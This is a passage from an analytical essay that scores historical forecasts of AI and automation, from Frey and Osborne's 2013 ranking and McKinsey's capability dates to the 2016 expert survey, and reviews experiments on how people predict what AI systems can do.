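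His two reasons were that AI could not invent, because someone has to give it a goal, and that it had no compassion. Even if it faked compassion, he wrote, nobody would want to hear from a chatbot that they had cancer. The first reason is about what machines can do, but the cancer example is about what people will accept, which a more capable machine would not necessarily change.

The advice changed little after LLMs arrived. For the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, the job site Indeed had GPT-4o rate its own ability to replace people in more than 2,800 skills. The report concluded that empathy and active listening showed no potential for substitution, because of their "physical and deeply human components". This is weak evidence, because the model was rating itself, the scoring included the need for physical presence, and an LLM may repeat what people have written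 about the limits of machines.

### The ranking compared with exposure to LLMs

Researchers have since estimated which occupations LLMs could affect most. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) counts a task as exposed if an LLM could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. A task that would also need additional software counts as half. By this measure, human raters judged these five occupations most exposed:

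| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Exposure to LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Survey researchers | 23% | 84.4% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | 82.5% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 82.4% |
| Public relations specialists | 18% | 80.6% |
| Animal scientists | 6.1% | 77.8% |

Frey and Osborne had put four of the five in their low-risk group and none in their high-risk group. Picking the most exposed occupations exaggerates the contrast, but *GPTs are GPTs* also found a negative relationship between Frey and Osborne's probabilities and exposure to LLMs across several hundred occupations, after allowing for pay and other measures of automation. It attributes this to physical work, which LLMs hardly affect.

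The relationship with pay and education also reversed. Frey and Osborne found that better-paid and better-educated workers were much less at risk, whereas exposure to LLMs tends to rise with pay. Exposure averaged 6% in occupations that need little preparation, such as dishwashing and floor sanding, and 47% in those that typically need a bachelor's degree.

*How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023) describes a different measure, by Felten and colleagues, that links ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to 52 human abilities. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), exposure by this measure is also highest in higher-skilled occupations.

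Frey and Osborne did better with office work. They gave tax preparers a 99% probability of computerisation, legal secretaries 98% and accountants 94%, and these occupations also score very high on some measures of exposure to LLMs. Their question was broader than LLM exposure, though, because it included robots and had no fixed date. A low LLM exposure score for dishwashers therefore doesn't show that the job will never disappear.

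The exposure scores are themselves forecasts and may repeat old mistakes. *GPTs are GPTs* gave lower scores to occupations that rely on science and critical thinking, other skills being equal. That was a judgement about the models of 2023, before AI systems began to prove new theorems.

Records of what people use AI for provide a partial check on the 2023 ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares the scores from that study with observed use of Anthropic's Claude in 756 occupations and reports a correlation of 0.64. However, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) explains that Anthropic's measure of observed exposure sets a task to zero if the earlier study judged it infeasible, so the two measures would agree to some extent even if the 2023 ratings were poor.

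*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) lists computer programmers, market research analysts and financial analysts among the occupations with high observed use of AI. In 2013, Frey and Osborne gave these occupations probabilities of computerisation of 48%, 61% and 23%, all lower than the probability they gave dishwashers.

### Persuasion and care

The social bottleneck needs separate evidence, because a model can write well without being able to influence or comfort anyone. In 2013 Frey and Osborne noted that chatbots had failed to convince the judges of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test. They blamed the chatbots' lack of common sense, and assumed that people would have to supply it to the machine even though they find it hard to put into words. Bar-Hillel had made the same assumption about translation, and LLMs avoided the problem in both cases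 by learning from text.

Their forecast was wrong about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Asking for a donation is a stricter test than asking whether someone has changed their mind, because donating takes money.

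In 2013, Frey and Osborne ranked telemarketers as the workers most likely to be automated, with a probability of 99%, although their work consists largely of persuading strangers. They explained that such jobs involve interaction but don't necessarily require much social intelligence. This exception makes the social intelligence bottleneck hard to test, because once a machine has mastered a task, anyone can say that the task never needed much social intelligence.

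Evidence on care is more limited. Ayers and colleagues (2023) had health professionals compare physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 patient questions from an online forum. The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of comparisons and rated its answers more empathetic. The physicians were volunteers answering strangers, often briefly, so the study did not compare ChatGPT with doctors' best work.

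In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) studied 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave some participants access to a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group, whose members rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist. But the trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist, and staff reviewed its messages and contacted participants when it made a mistake.

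These studies are evidence against Lee's suggestion that people would not accept imitation compassion, at least for written advice and support, but they don't show that people want a robot nanny.

### A verdict on each bottleneck

Frey and Osborne expected the main problems in perception and manipulation to remain partly unsolved for a decade or two, and so far they have been right. But they gave this bottleneck too little weight when they ranked occupations. They estimated a 96% probability of computerisation for restaurant cooks and 69% for hotel and household cleaners, although both work with irregular objects in cluttered places.

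The forecast about creative occupations is also right so far if it means that machines will not fully replace the people in them. Writers and designers still have work, though the two decades are not over. But the forecast is wrong about the order of automation, because LLMs could do much of a writer's work well before robots could do most of a cleaner's.

The forecast that social intelligence would be a bottleneck has proved wrong for persuasion and much written conversation. It has held so far for work that requires someone to be physically present, such as nursing or childcare. That may be because machines lack suitable bodies or because people prefer human company, and either could be true even if computers are capable of social intelligence.

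### The reappraisal of 2023

Ten years after their original study, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated what computers could do. They acknowledged that computers now met both of their requirements for making a joke, though they now described the first less demandingly, as a large database of human jokes. They also accepted that AI could take over many social tasks that people do remotely.

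Even so, they kept all three bottlenecks in a narrower form. They argued that in-person relationships would remain human because LLMs have no bodies and customers would not trust a system that makes things up. They thought AI might write another Batman plot but not Ingmar Bergman's *The Seventh Seal*, and they asked what prompt could have produced Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal he presented as art in 1917. In their view, it is unclear what a machine should optimise for when the aim is something entirely new. They also expected driverless vehicles to stay mostly in structured places such as harbours and mines, although in 2013 they had labelled taxi driving automatable.

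Frey and Osborne doubted that larger models would change this. They argued that LLMs had already been trained on much of the internet, that AI-written text would lower the quality of what remained, and that training on synthetic data could damage a model. In *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* (2023), they added that chip improvements might slow around 2025 and that training used a great deal of energy. They also argued that models trained on average text would produce average work.

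The Remote Labor Index would have supported Frey and Osborne for two years. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) built this test from real freelance projects, including architecture, product design and animation, that clients had paid professionals to do. An AI agent succeeds on a project if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them.

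In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3% of the projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each managed about 21%. In 2013 Frey and Osborne had given architects a 1.8% probability of being automated, animators 1.5% and industrial designers 3.7%. The best agent still fails on most projects, and completing a brief leaves out much of a designer's work, such as finding clients and working out what they want. But a rise in the success rate from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the view that AI's scope was close to its limit.

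Frey and Osborne's forecast applied only "in the absence of major breakthroughs". Developers have since built larger models and also trained them to reason in steps and to satisfy verifiers. Frey and Osborne never defined a major breakthrough, so it is unclear whether this counts as one, and the conditional forecast can't be scored. If we ignore the condition, the forecast was wrong about work done on a computer. Their argument about average text was also wrong, since Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

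Frey and Osborne's question about what to optimise for was more useful. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics, where a proof checker provides a clear goal, and nobody has an equivalent for a new art form. In a footnote to their reappraisal, they observed that developers could fix made-up answers where there was a clear benchmark of truth, but they thought such cases were rare and so expected little from them.

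### Jobs at risk and jobs lost

News reports often treated the 47% as a prediction of unemployment, but Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, equipment prices, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs that automation might create. High employment today therefore doesn't refute the study, and job losses among writers would not by themselves show what machines can do.

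Exposure scores have the same limitation. If AI halves the time a report takes, a firm may employ fewer analysts or order more reports. Frey and Osborne added another difficulty in 2023, using the example of lamplighters. Electric lamps first made the job so easy that children could do it, and later an operator at a substation could switch on all the lamps at once, without anyone building a robot to climb lampposts with a torch. Checking which of a lamplighter's tasks a machine could do would have wrongly suggested that the job was safe.

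Evidence about employment since ChatGPT is mixed. In a 2025 study of US payrolls, reviewed by Steele and Cruz, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found declines of up to 13% among early- and mid-career workers in the occupations most exposed to full automation. Lambert and Schindler argue in a 2026 study that remote work better explains the fall in entry-level hiring. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones generative AI can do (the correlation is 0.7 in Lambert and Schindler's data). *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the decline to before the chatbot's release.

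Steele and Cruz also describe a study of nearly 22,000 firms. Those that spent most on AI had 10.2% more employees two years after they began, with most of the growth in entry-level roles. But these firms spent only about $33 a month per employee, which seems too little to have caused so much hiring. Growing companies may be more willing to buy AI tools.

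## Two sets of dated forecasts from 2016 and 2017

Frey and Osborne never said when a job would become automatable, but two other groups dated their forecasts. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would manage 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. In 2017, the consultancy McKinsey estimated when machines would match people at broad capabilities such as creativity and logical reasoning. Creativity is a faculty in the everyday picture of the mind, whereas folding laundry is a task that an observer can check. Comparing the two sets of forecasts is therefore a rough test of whether people forecast tasks better than faculties.

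### McKinsey's dates for capabilities

In 2017, McKinsey estimated how much working time machines could take over, and how soon. McKinsey's update, *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), outlines the method. The analysts divided about 850 occupations into more than 2,100 activities. Experts estimated when technology would match the median person, and then the top quarter of people, in the capabilities those activities require. For example, marking a literature student's essay requires language understanding, so a late estimate for that capability pushes back the estimated date for automating the marking.

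The analysts estimated adoption last, in a separate calculation. They allowed time for companies to build products, compared the cost of machines with wages, and allowed more time for the technology to spread. In 2017 their middle scenario had machines doing half of people's work activities by about 2053. In 2023 they changed the date to 2045.

One mistaken date can distort many of these results at once. For example, activities that require language understanding take up a quarter of all working time. In 2023 McKinsey raised its estimate of the share of working time that existing technology could automate, from about 50% to between 60% and 70%, mainly because machines had become better at understanding language.

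McKinsey also published a chart of its old and new dates for each capability, all of them approximate:

| Capability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 2055 | 2025 | 30 |
| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 | 25 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | 2043 | 2023 | 20 |
| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 | 2033 | 17 |
| Social and emotional output | 2048 | 2031 | 17 |
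| Coordination with multiple agents | 2045 | 2035 | 10 |
| Social and emotional sensing | 2037 | 2030 | 7 |
| Generating novel patterns and categories | 2023 | 2020 | 3 |
| Sensory perception | No change | No change | 0 |

McKinsey's three largest corrections were to language understanding, creativity and reasoning, which people tend to regard as distinctively human. We would expect this pattern if a folk theory had shaped the 2017 dates. But the corrections are also McKinsey's opinions, and they could be wrong too. It moved creativity and reasoning to 2023, for example, because it judged that machines had just reached the human level.

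The dates are also less definite than they look. For language understanding, McKinsey's 2023 report gives 2027 as the earliest date in the 2017 work, although the chart shows 2055. The new earliest date was 2023, four years before McKinsey had once considered possible. McKinsey also narrowed the range between its early and late scenarios, citing greater confidence, although having just moved one date by 30 years was a better reason to widen it.

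### What would count as human-level creativity?

In 2017 McKinsey expected machines to generate novel patterns and categories by about 2023 but not to be creative until about 2048. It isn't clear from the labels why creativity should arrive 25 years later.

Forecasting a date for "human-level creativity" requires choosing a task, a group of people to compare the machine with, and a judge. McKinsey chose the people (the median and the top quarter) and limited the comparison to tasks that businesses need from workers. The chart does not specify a particular task or judge, though the date depends heavily on both.

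By 2024, AI had reached the human level in naming unrelated words and writing short poems, and by 2025 in imitating a famous author for a few hundred words, though the results depended on the task and the judge. No comparable test measures whether AI can find a subject worth a whole novel. The 2048 date was much too late for several of these tasks, but it cannot be scored as a forecast about creativity in general.

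Reasoning has the same problem. The Riemann proof makes the forecast of 2043 look far too late, while agents' failures at long office tasks in 2026 make the forecast of 2023 for "problem solving" look too early. A single date doesn't suit sensory perception either, because naming the objects in a photograph proved far easier for machines than judging where to hold them.

### The researchers' dates for tasks

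*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a survey from May and June 2016. The survey went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 21% replied. Questions about each task went to a random subset of at least 24 people.

AI Impacts, the research project that ran the survey, gives the full wording in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance that a task was feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

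Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers. This curve, *F<sub>i</sub>*(*t*), gives the probability that person *i* would assign to the task being feasible within *t* years. They then averaged the curves of all *n* people who had considered the task:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

The median wait is the value of *t* at which this average reaches 50%. These are the waits for eight of the tasks:

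| Task | Median wait in years | Approximate date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 5.6 | 2022 | Apparently not met, since robots are still slow |
| Translate about as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation | 8.0 | 2024 | Very probably met, though disputed in 2023 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 | 2024 | Met by 2023, with a dispute over the exact conditions |
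| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 9.6 | 2026 | Met, though disputed in early 2023 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 11.4 | 2027 | Unsettled |
| Write a story or novel good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 33.0 | 2049 | Unsettled |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 | 2050 | Met |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish, and choose which theorems to prove | 43.4 | 2059 | Largely met, with a dispute over who chooses the theorems |

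These researchers expected AI to translate, write essays and answer factual questions within about ten years, and they were roughly right.

The forecasts were far too pessimistic about mathematics. Given AxiomProver's Putnam result in 2025 and the much harder theorems that AI systems have proved since, the Putnam forecast was about 24 years too late. The forecast for mathematical research was about 33 years too late, unless its requirement that machines choose their own theorems rules out the recent results. People had posed the most famous of those problems long before AI systems solved them. OpenAI's release of hundreds of results in one day does at least suggest that AI systems now produce such results routinely.

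The surveyed researchers were too optimistic about laundry. No robot could keep up with a shop employee by 2022, the date they had forecast, and when Grace and others repeated the survey in October 2023, researchers still placed this ability in the future.

The outcomes for songs and bestsellers are harder to judge because the researchers had to predict whether the work would be "good enough" for a chart or list. A song can reach the Top 40 because a famous singer promotes it, and an equally good song may never find an audience. The song forecast also doesn't come due until late 2027. The experiments with short passages are little help in judging the bestseller forecast, because a novel has to hold a reader's attention for hundreds of pages. If a machine writes a bestseller in the next few years, the forecast date will have been about two decades too late.

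The waits are also less precise than their decimal places imply, because the answers depended on how the question was asked. Researchers asked for a year gave AI a 50% chance of writing the school essay within 7 years. Those asked for a probability gave it a 25% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 20. The averaging method also affected the results. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, combined the same 2016 answers differently and got 2059 for the bestseller instead of 2049.

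### Levermore's scoring

In early 2023 Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities checked all 32 tasks and judged that AI had achieved ten of them (Levermore 2023, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). The researchers' forecasts had implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been 0.26 if the researchers had made every predicted wait 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had divided every wait by 1.5. Up to that point, then, their forecasts did not seem to have been too early or too late overall.

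Levermore's first version gave a score of 0.19. He then changed two judgements after readers persuaded him that AI had not beaten the very best players of the video game StarCraft and that it could explain its moves in games.

Levermore used only the answers from people who had named years for fixed probabilities. He took the chance they had given each task of being feasible five and a half years after the survey, and rounded it down to 10%, 50% or 90% (or up to 10% if it was lower). For the school essay, the median answers were a 10% chance after 2 years and a 50% chance after 7. The check fell between those dates, so the essay counted as a 10% forecast, although a straight line between the two answers would give 38%.

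His table is detailed enough to reproduce the calculation:

$$\frac{6\times 0.81+7\times 0.25+19\times 0.01}{32}\approx 0.21$$

Machines had done six tasks that counted as 10% forecasts, and each adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the total squared error. Seven tasks at 50% add 0.25 each, whatever the outcome. The other 19 forecasts were confident and correct. The six surprises account for about 70% of the total. Four of them involved producing text or code: writing Python, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, and explaining moves in games. The other two were transcribing speech and making a video of a scene from a new angle. So even researchers who expected machines to use language well were surprised by how soon some of these abilities arrived.

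Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, which gave a score of 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest. However, he shuffled them only once. Someone who expected nine successes but didn't know which tasks would succeed could have given every task a 28% chance and scored 0.22. By this measure, the researchers' knowledge of individual tasks improved their score very little, though Levermore's rounding may have hidden some of their skill.

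The score also depends on disputed judgements. Levermore marked the school essay as not achieved. He later agreed that Bing's chatbot met the standard, though it had come out slightly too late to count, and calculated that including it would raise the score to 0.24. On translation, he relied partly on three bilingual friends who thought they were better than AI, but a reader who had tried ChatGPT thought it had passed. Levermore also marked beating professional testers at all Atari games as not achieved, but Zhang and colleagues say DeepMind's Agent57 did this in 2020.

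Each of these three changes would add 0.025 to the score. Together they would raise it to 0.29, worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts doubted that the Python task had been achieved, because the question allowed the system only a specification and some examples of sorted lists, while real models had trained on existing sorting programs. Accepting this objection alone would instead lower the score to 0.19.

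Levermore counted only public achievements, whereas the surveyed researchers had forecast what a well-funded laboratory could do if it tried. They had expected AI to beat people at the video game Angry Birds within about four years, for example, and it may have failed because no leading laboratory made a serious attempt.

How accurate the forecasts look also depends on when they are scored. Zhang and colleagues found that the 2016 forecasts implied about four achievements by January 2022, but counted two. The surveyed researchers therefore looked slightly optimistic, though the difference could easily be chance. The ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026. Researchers who answered in probabilities had given AI a 5% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by then, which it did, and a 55% chance of folding laundry, which it did not. The first error was much more confident and adds 0.90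 to a Brier total, while the second adds 0.30.

### How the dates moved in later surveys

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues put 18 of the tasks, some with slightly different wording, to a new group of researchers. Thirteen of the dates moved earlier. The bestseller moved 24.7 years earlier, to 2034, the Putnam competition 29.3 years and publishable theorems 11.9 years. These changes are more impressive because the new question was stricter, asking when someone would achieve the task and make it public. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models may explain the change for bestsellers. Researchers had therefore started to revise their views before GPT-3 appeared.

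But each task had only about 36 forecasts, and few of the changes were statistically significant. The Putnam result, for example, was significant on one test but not on another.

Grace and others repeated the survey in 2022 and again in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 researchers took part in 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 original tasks and later for the other 11, and the average change was only one year.

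Experience with capable language models evidently did not correct researchers' view of mathematics, and their forecasts for it hardly changed. Among researchers who answered by naming years, the predicted date for AI to write a bestseller moved about six years earlier between 2022 and 2023, while the date for publishable theorems stayed the same. In 2023 the researchers expected to wait 22 years for such theorems and 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem less than three years later. The question required the system to work without further human input, but a forecast of 2050 would still look wrong under a strict reading of that condition.

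Forecasts for other tasks moved later as the predicted dates approached. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compare the later surveys with 18 of the forecasts from 2016, and find that 15 had moved later and 3 earlier. This seems to conflict with the shift towards earlier dates in 2019, though the 2019 survey used a different question and a different way of averaging. Some respondents may not have known what AI could already do. Levermore noticed that in 2022 researchers still predicted a wait for several tasks that he thought AI had already completed.

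### Did the unit of forecasting matter?

The two sets of forecasts differed most on language. McKinsey's chart put human-level language understanding at around 2055, while the researchers expected AI to translate competently by 2024 and write good school essays by 2026. The researchers may have done better because they thought about tasks instead of mental faculties.

Two studies cannot establish that. McKinsey's experts and the conference authors were different people and may have known different things. They also answered different questions. McKinsey asked about the level of language understanding that business requires across many kinds of work, while the conference authors considered one task at a time, with a leading laboratory free to concentrate on it. So even forecasters with identical beliefs would have given McKinsey the later date.

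Even for concrete tasks, the researchers' forecasts followed much the same order in which most people would rank the tasks by difficulty for a person. They placed laundry first, then translation and simple code, then essays and songs, and put novels and mathematics decades later. They may have relied on a folk theory, or on what they knew of the programs of 2016, which were poor at original mathematics. The survey did not collect their reasons, so we cannot tell which mattered more.

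There is better evidence that the unit affects people's answers. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked a subset the same about every *occupation*. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. Yet the average forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years for all tasks, but within 122 years for all occupations. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have contributed to the difference.

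This shows that the wording of a question can move a forecast by decades, but not which wording produces the more accurate forecast. A direct test would randomly assign similar experts to forecast when AI will achieve either "creativity" or a particular creative task, with a standard of success fixed in advance for both. McKinsey moved its date for creativity from 2048 to 2023, but nobody can check either date without such a standard. The researchers' forecasts about laundry and the Putnam competition were specific enough to check, and they were wrong.

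## What the failed forecasts share, and other explanations for them

The surveyed researchers were too optimistic about laundry and far too pessimistic about the Putnam competition. Both errors put the task that people find easier first. Several other forecasters made similar mistakes, as a comparison of the eight cases shows:

| Case | Forecast | How it divided minds or tasks | Condition | Verdict |
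|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace, 1843, and later critics | Machines originate nothing; later, LLMs will never write high-quality poetry | Execution and origination; later, creativity as a human faculty | Lovelace: the machine only follows operations people specify. Critics: none | Lovelace right under her condition; critics wrong about poems for ordinary readers |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Digital computers will make little progress at chess and Go | Calculation and intuition | On a generous reading, people write the rules | Wrong; under the condition, right for Go only |
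| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | No imaginable program will choose the right meaning of "pen" | Language as dependent on knowledge and thought | Elsewhere in the survey: machines cannot learn | Wrong; right under the condition |
| Moravec, 1988 | Reasoning is easy for machines, perception and movement hard | Human faculties, ranked by evolutionary age | Limited computing power | Wrong about recognising objects; right so far about handling them |
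| Lucas, 1961, and Penrose | No machine can match a mathematician's insight | Mechanical rules and insight | None | Impossible to score; the popular version, about proofs, is wrong |
| Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003 | Computers replace people in routine tasks only | Routine and non-routine | Programmers must write explicit rules | Right for its time; a poor guide to machines that learn |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Three bottlenecks will hold back automation for a decade or two | Manipulation, creativity, social intelligence | No major breakthroughs (added in 2023) | Right so far about manipulation; wrong about persuasion and the order of automation |
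| McKinsey and the surveyed researchers, 2016–17 | Human-level creativity around 2048; laundry by 2022, the Putnam by 2050 | McKinsey: faculties. Researchers: tasks | Researchers: a leading laboratory tries | McKinsey's date impossible to score; laundry too early, the Putnam too late |

Four of these forecasts are at least partly correct under a condition the forecaster stated or implied, usually that people write the machine's rules. The remaining errors rest largely on three assumptions.

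### Three assumptions

Several forecasters assumed that a machine has to do a task the way people do. Simon thought a champion chess program would need a master's rules of thumb, and Dreyfus thought it would need a master's perception of the board. Deep Blue won mainly by searching far more positions than any master could, though it also used hand-coded chess knowledge. Even Moravec expected machines to reason well only after they could perceive, the order in which evolution produced the two abilities.

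Susskind made the same complaint about economists, but the assumption was partly right. A strong Go program does need something that works like whole-board judgement, and a good translator does need to know that playpens are bigger than toy boxes. Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel correctly identified these requirements but wrongly thought that a digital computer could not meet them.

Forecasters also assumed that a word such as "creativity" or "perception" names a single ability that a machine either has or lacks. McKinsey, for example, gave one date for creativity. Yet LLMs wrote poems that pleased ordinary readers before they wrote passages that trained readers preferred, and there is still no good evidence that they equal the best human writers. The gap was wider in perception, where machines could name the objects in photographs years before they could reliably pick them up. Hofstadter made the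 same mistake on a larger scale in 1979, when he speculated about chess and general intelligence.

The third assumption is that what is difficult for people will be difficult for machines. Frey and Osborne relied on it when they used ratings of human dexterity to estimate how much dexterity a machine would need. The assumption sometimes holds within one narrow kind of task, as when GPT-3, like a child, made more mistakes as sums got longer. It is a poor guide across different kinds of task, since machines proved research-level theorems before they could reliably load a dishwasher. Moravec's opposite rule is no more reliable, partly because, as Narayanan argues, researchers mostly discuss the tasks that fit it.

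### Experiments on how people predict AI performance

Researchers have tested whether people make the second and third assumptions about real systems. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system chosen to be about as accurate as the people on each topic. Two-thirds of the workers then saw the true scores.

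To find out what abilities the workers attributed to the other player, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats a score as depending on the gap between ability and difficulty:

$$x_j = f(a_k - d_j)$$

Normally *x* is a player's real score on problem set *j*, *a* is the player's ability in topic *k*, and *d* is the difficulty of the set. Here *x* was a worker's guess at that score, so the method recovered the abilities and difficulties that the worker assumed.

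Workers who saw no true scores expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who saw the scores noticed that an AI was better at some topics than others, but they thought its abilities in the four topics were much more closely correlated than a person's. The true correlations were similar. After a weak AI's first round, for example, they lowered their estimates for every topic, including two where their estimates were already too low.

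This result is a problem for the folk-theory account. Someone who expects an AI's abilities to rise and fall together should not predict a machine that calculates perfectly but never writes a decent poem. However, people who hold the folk theory already expect machines to be capable of factual recall and algebra, so the experiment did not test the division that mattered in the old forecasts.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested the assumption that problems harder for people are also harder for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured how hard each was by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found them. It failed about one in five of both the easy and the hard problems.

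Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and 222 others to do the same for a randomly chosen person. For every 10-percentage-point increase in a problem's human failure rate, the estimates fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. People expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest.

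The effect may have been smaller for ChatGPT because people thought it was better at mathematics overall, which would make difficulty matter less, and not because they partly recognised that it was different. Among the tenth of participants most optimistic about other people, the estimates fell by 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

Participants also drew conclusions from single answers. They raised their expectations more when ChatGPT solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one, and lowered them more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. These inferences would be sensible about a student, but they were wrong about ChatGPT 3.5.

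Experience did not fully correct the mistake. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 people two sets of problems. Humans solved 78% of one set and 23% of the other, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the second set. Participants made 60 choices between human and AI and saw the result each time. By the end, 34% of participants still chose the AI for both sets when it had a name and a human manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box.

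People also decide which questions are relevant to one another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its answer to a different question and let them revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these responses, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles.

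For most random pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds. The program predicted, for example, that a wrong answer about chemistry would lower expectations about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect expectations about arithmetic. This seems to fit the folk picture of separate abilities better than Kelly and colleagues' result does. But the two findings are compatible, because one answer is much weaker evidence than a score on 12 questions.

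Generalising in this way often misled people. One LLM worked out which position a footballer was playing after several swaps, then failed an almost identical problem. Vafa and colleagues used their program to simulate people deciding when to rely on each of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best of the eight (0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1) if people relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, and worst (0.379) if they demanded 99% confidence. But the best score under that stricter rule was only 0.392, and the users were simulated, so this is weak evidence that better models mislead cautious people more.

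### Do experts make the same mistakes?

In these experiments, members of the public predicted the answers of existing systems. An AI researcher forecasting the next 30 years knows more but faces a harder question.

Using AI does not seem to be enough to correct people's expectations of it. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose themselves than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants with more experience of generative AI were no more accurate. But using a chatbot is very different from building one, and these problems concerned preferences, which have no correct answers.

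Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people project human difficulty onto AI partly because AI is hard to predict and they fall back on what they know about people. If that is right, experts should do this less when they know how a system works and more when they forecast far beyond current technology. The 2016 survey is consistent with this, since researchers did much better on translation and essays, which they expected soon, than on mathematics, which they put decades away. But they may have had technical reasons for both forecasts. The experiments show that people project human difficulty onto machines, but not how much this affected any particular expert.

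### Do human categories describe AI models?

The folk theory might still be useful if the abilities of AI models fell into the same groups as human ones. Psychologists find these groups by giving many people many tests and seeing which scores rise together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, with an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50. A single *general factor*, a statistical summary of what the tests have in common, accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores. Some tests correlate more strongly with each other than this factor explains, and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups them into broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge.

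Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied the same method to 591 LLMs and 12 tests. The average correlation was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Based on the human theory, they had expected four groups: reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. That model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. The data supported only one group besides the general factor, which combined knowledge with reading and writing. All the tests used text, which may have made the general factor look stronger than it would with a wider range of tasks.

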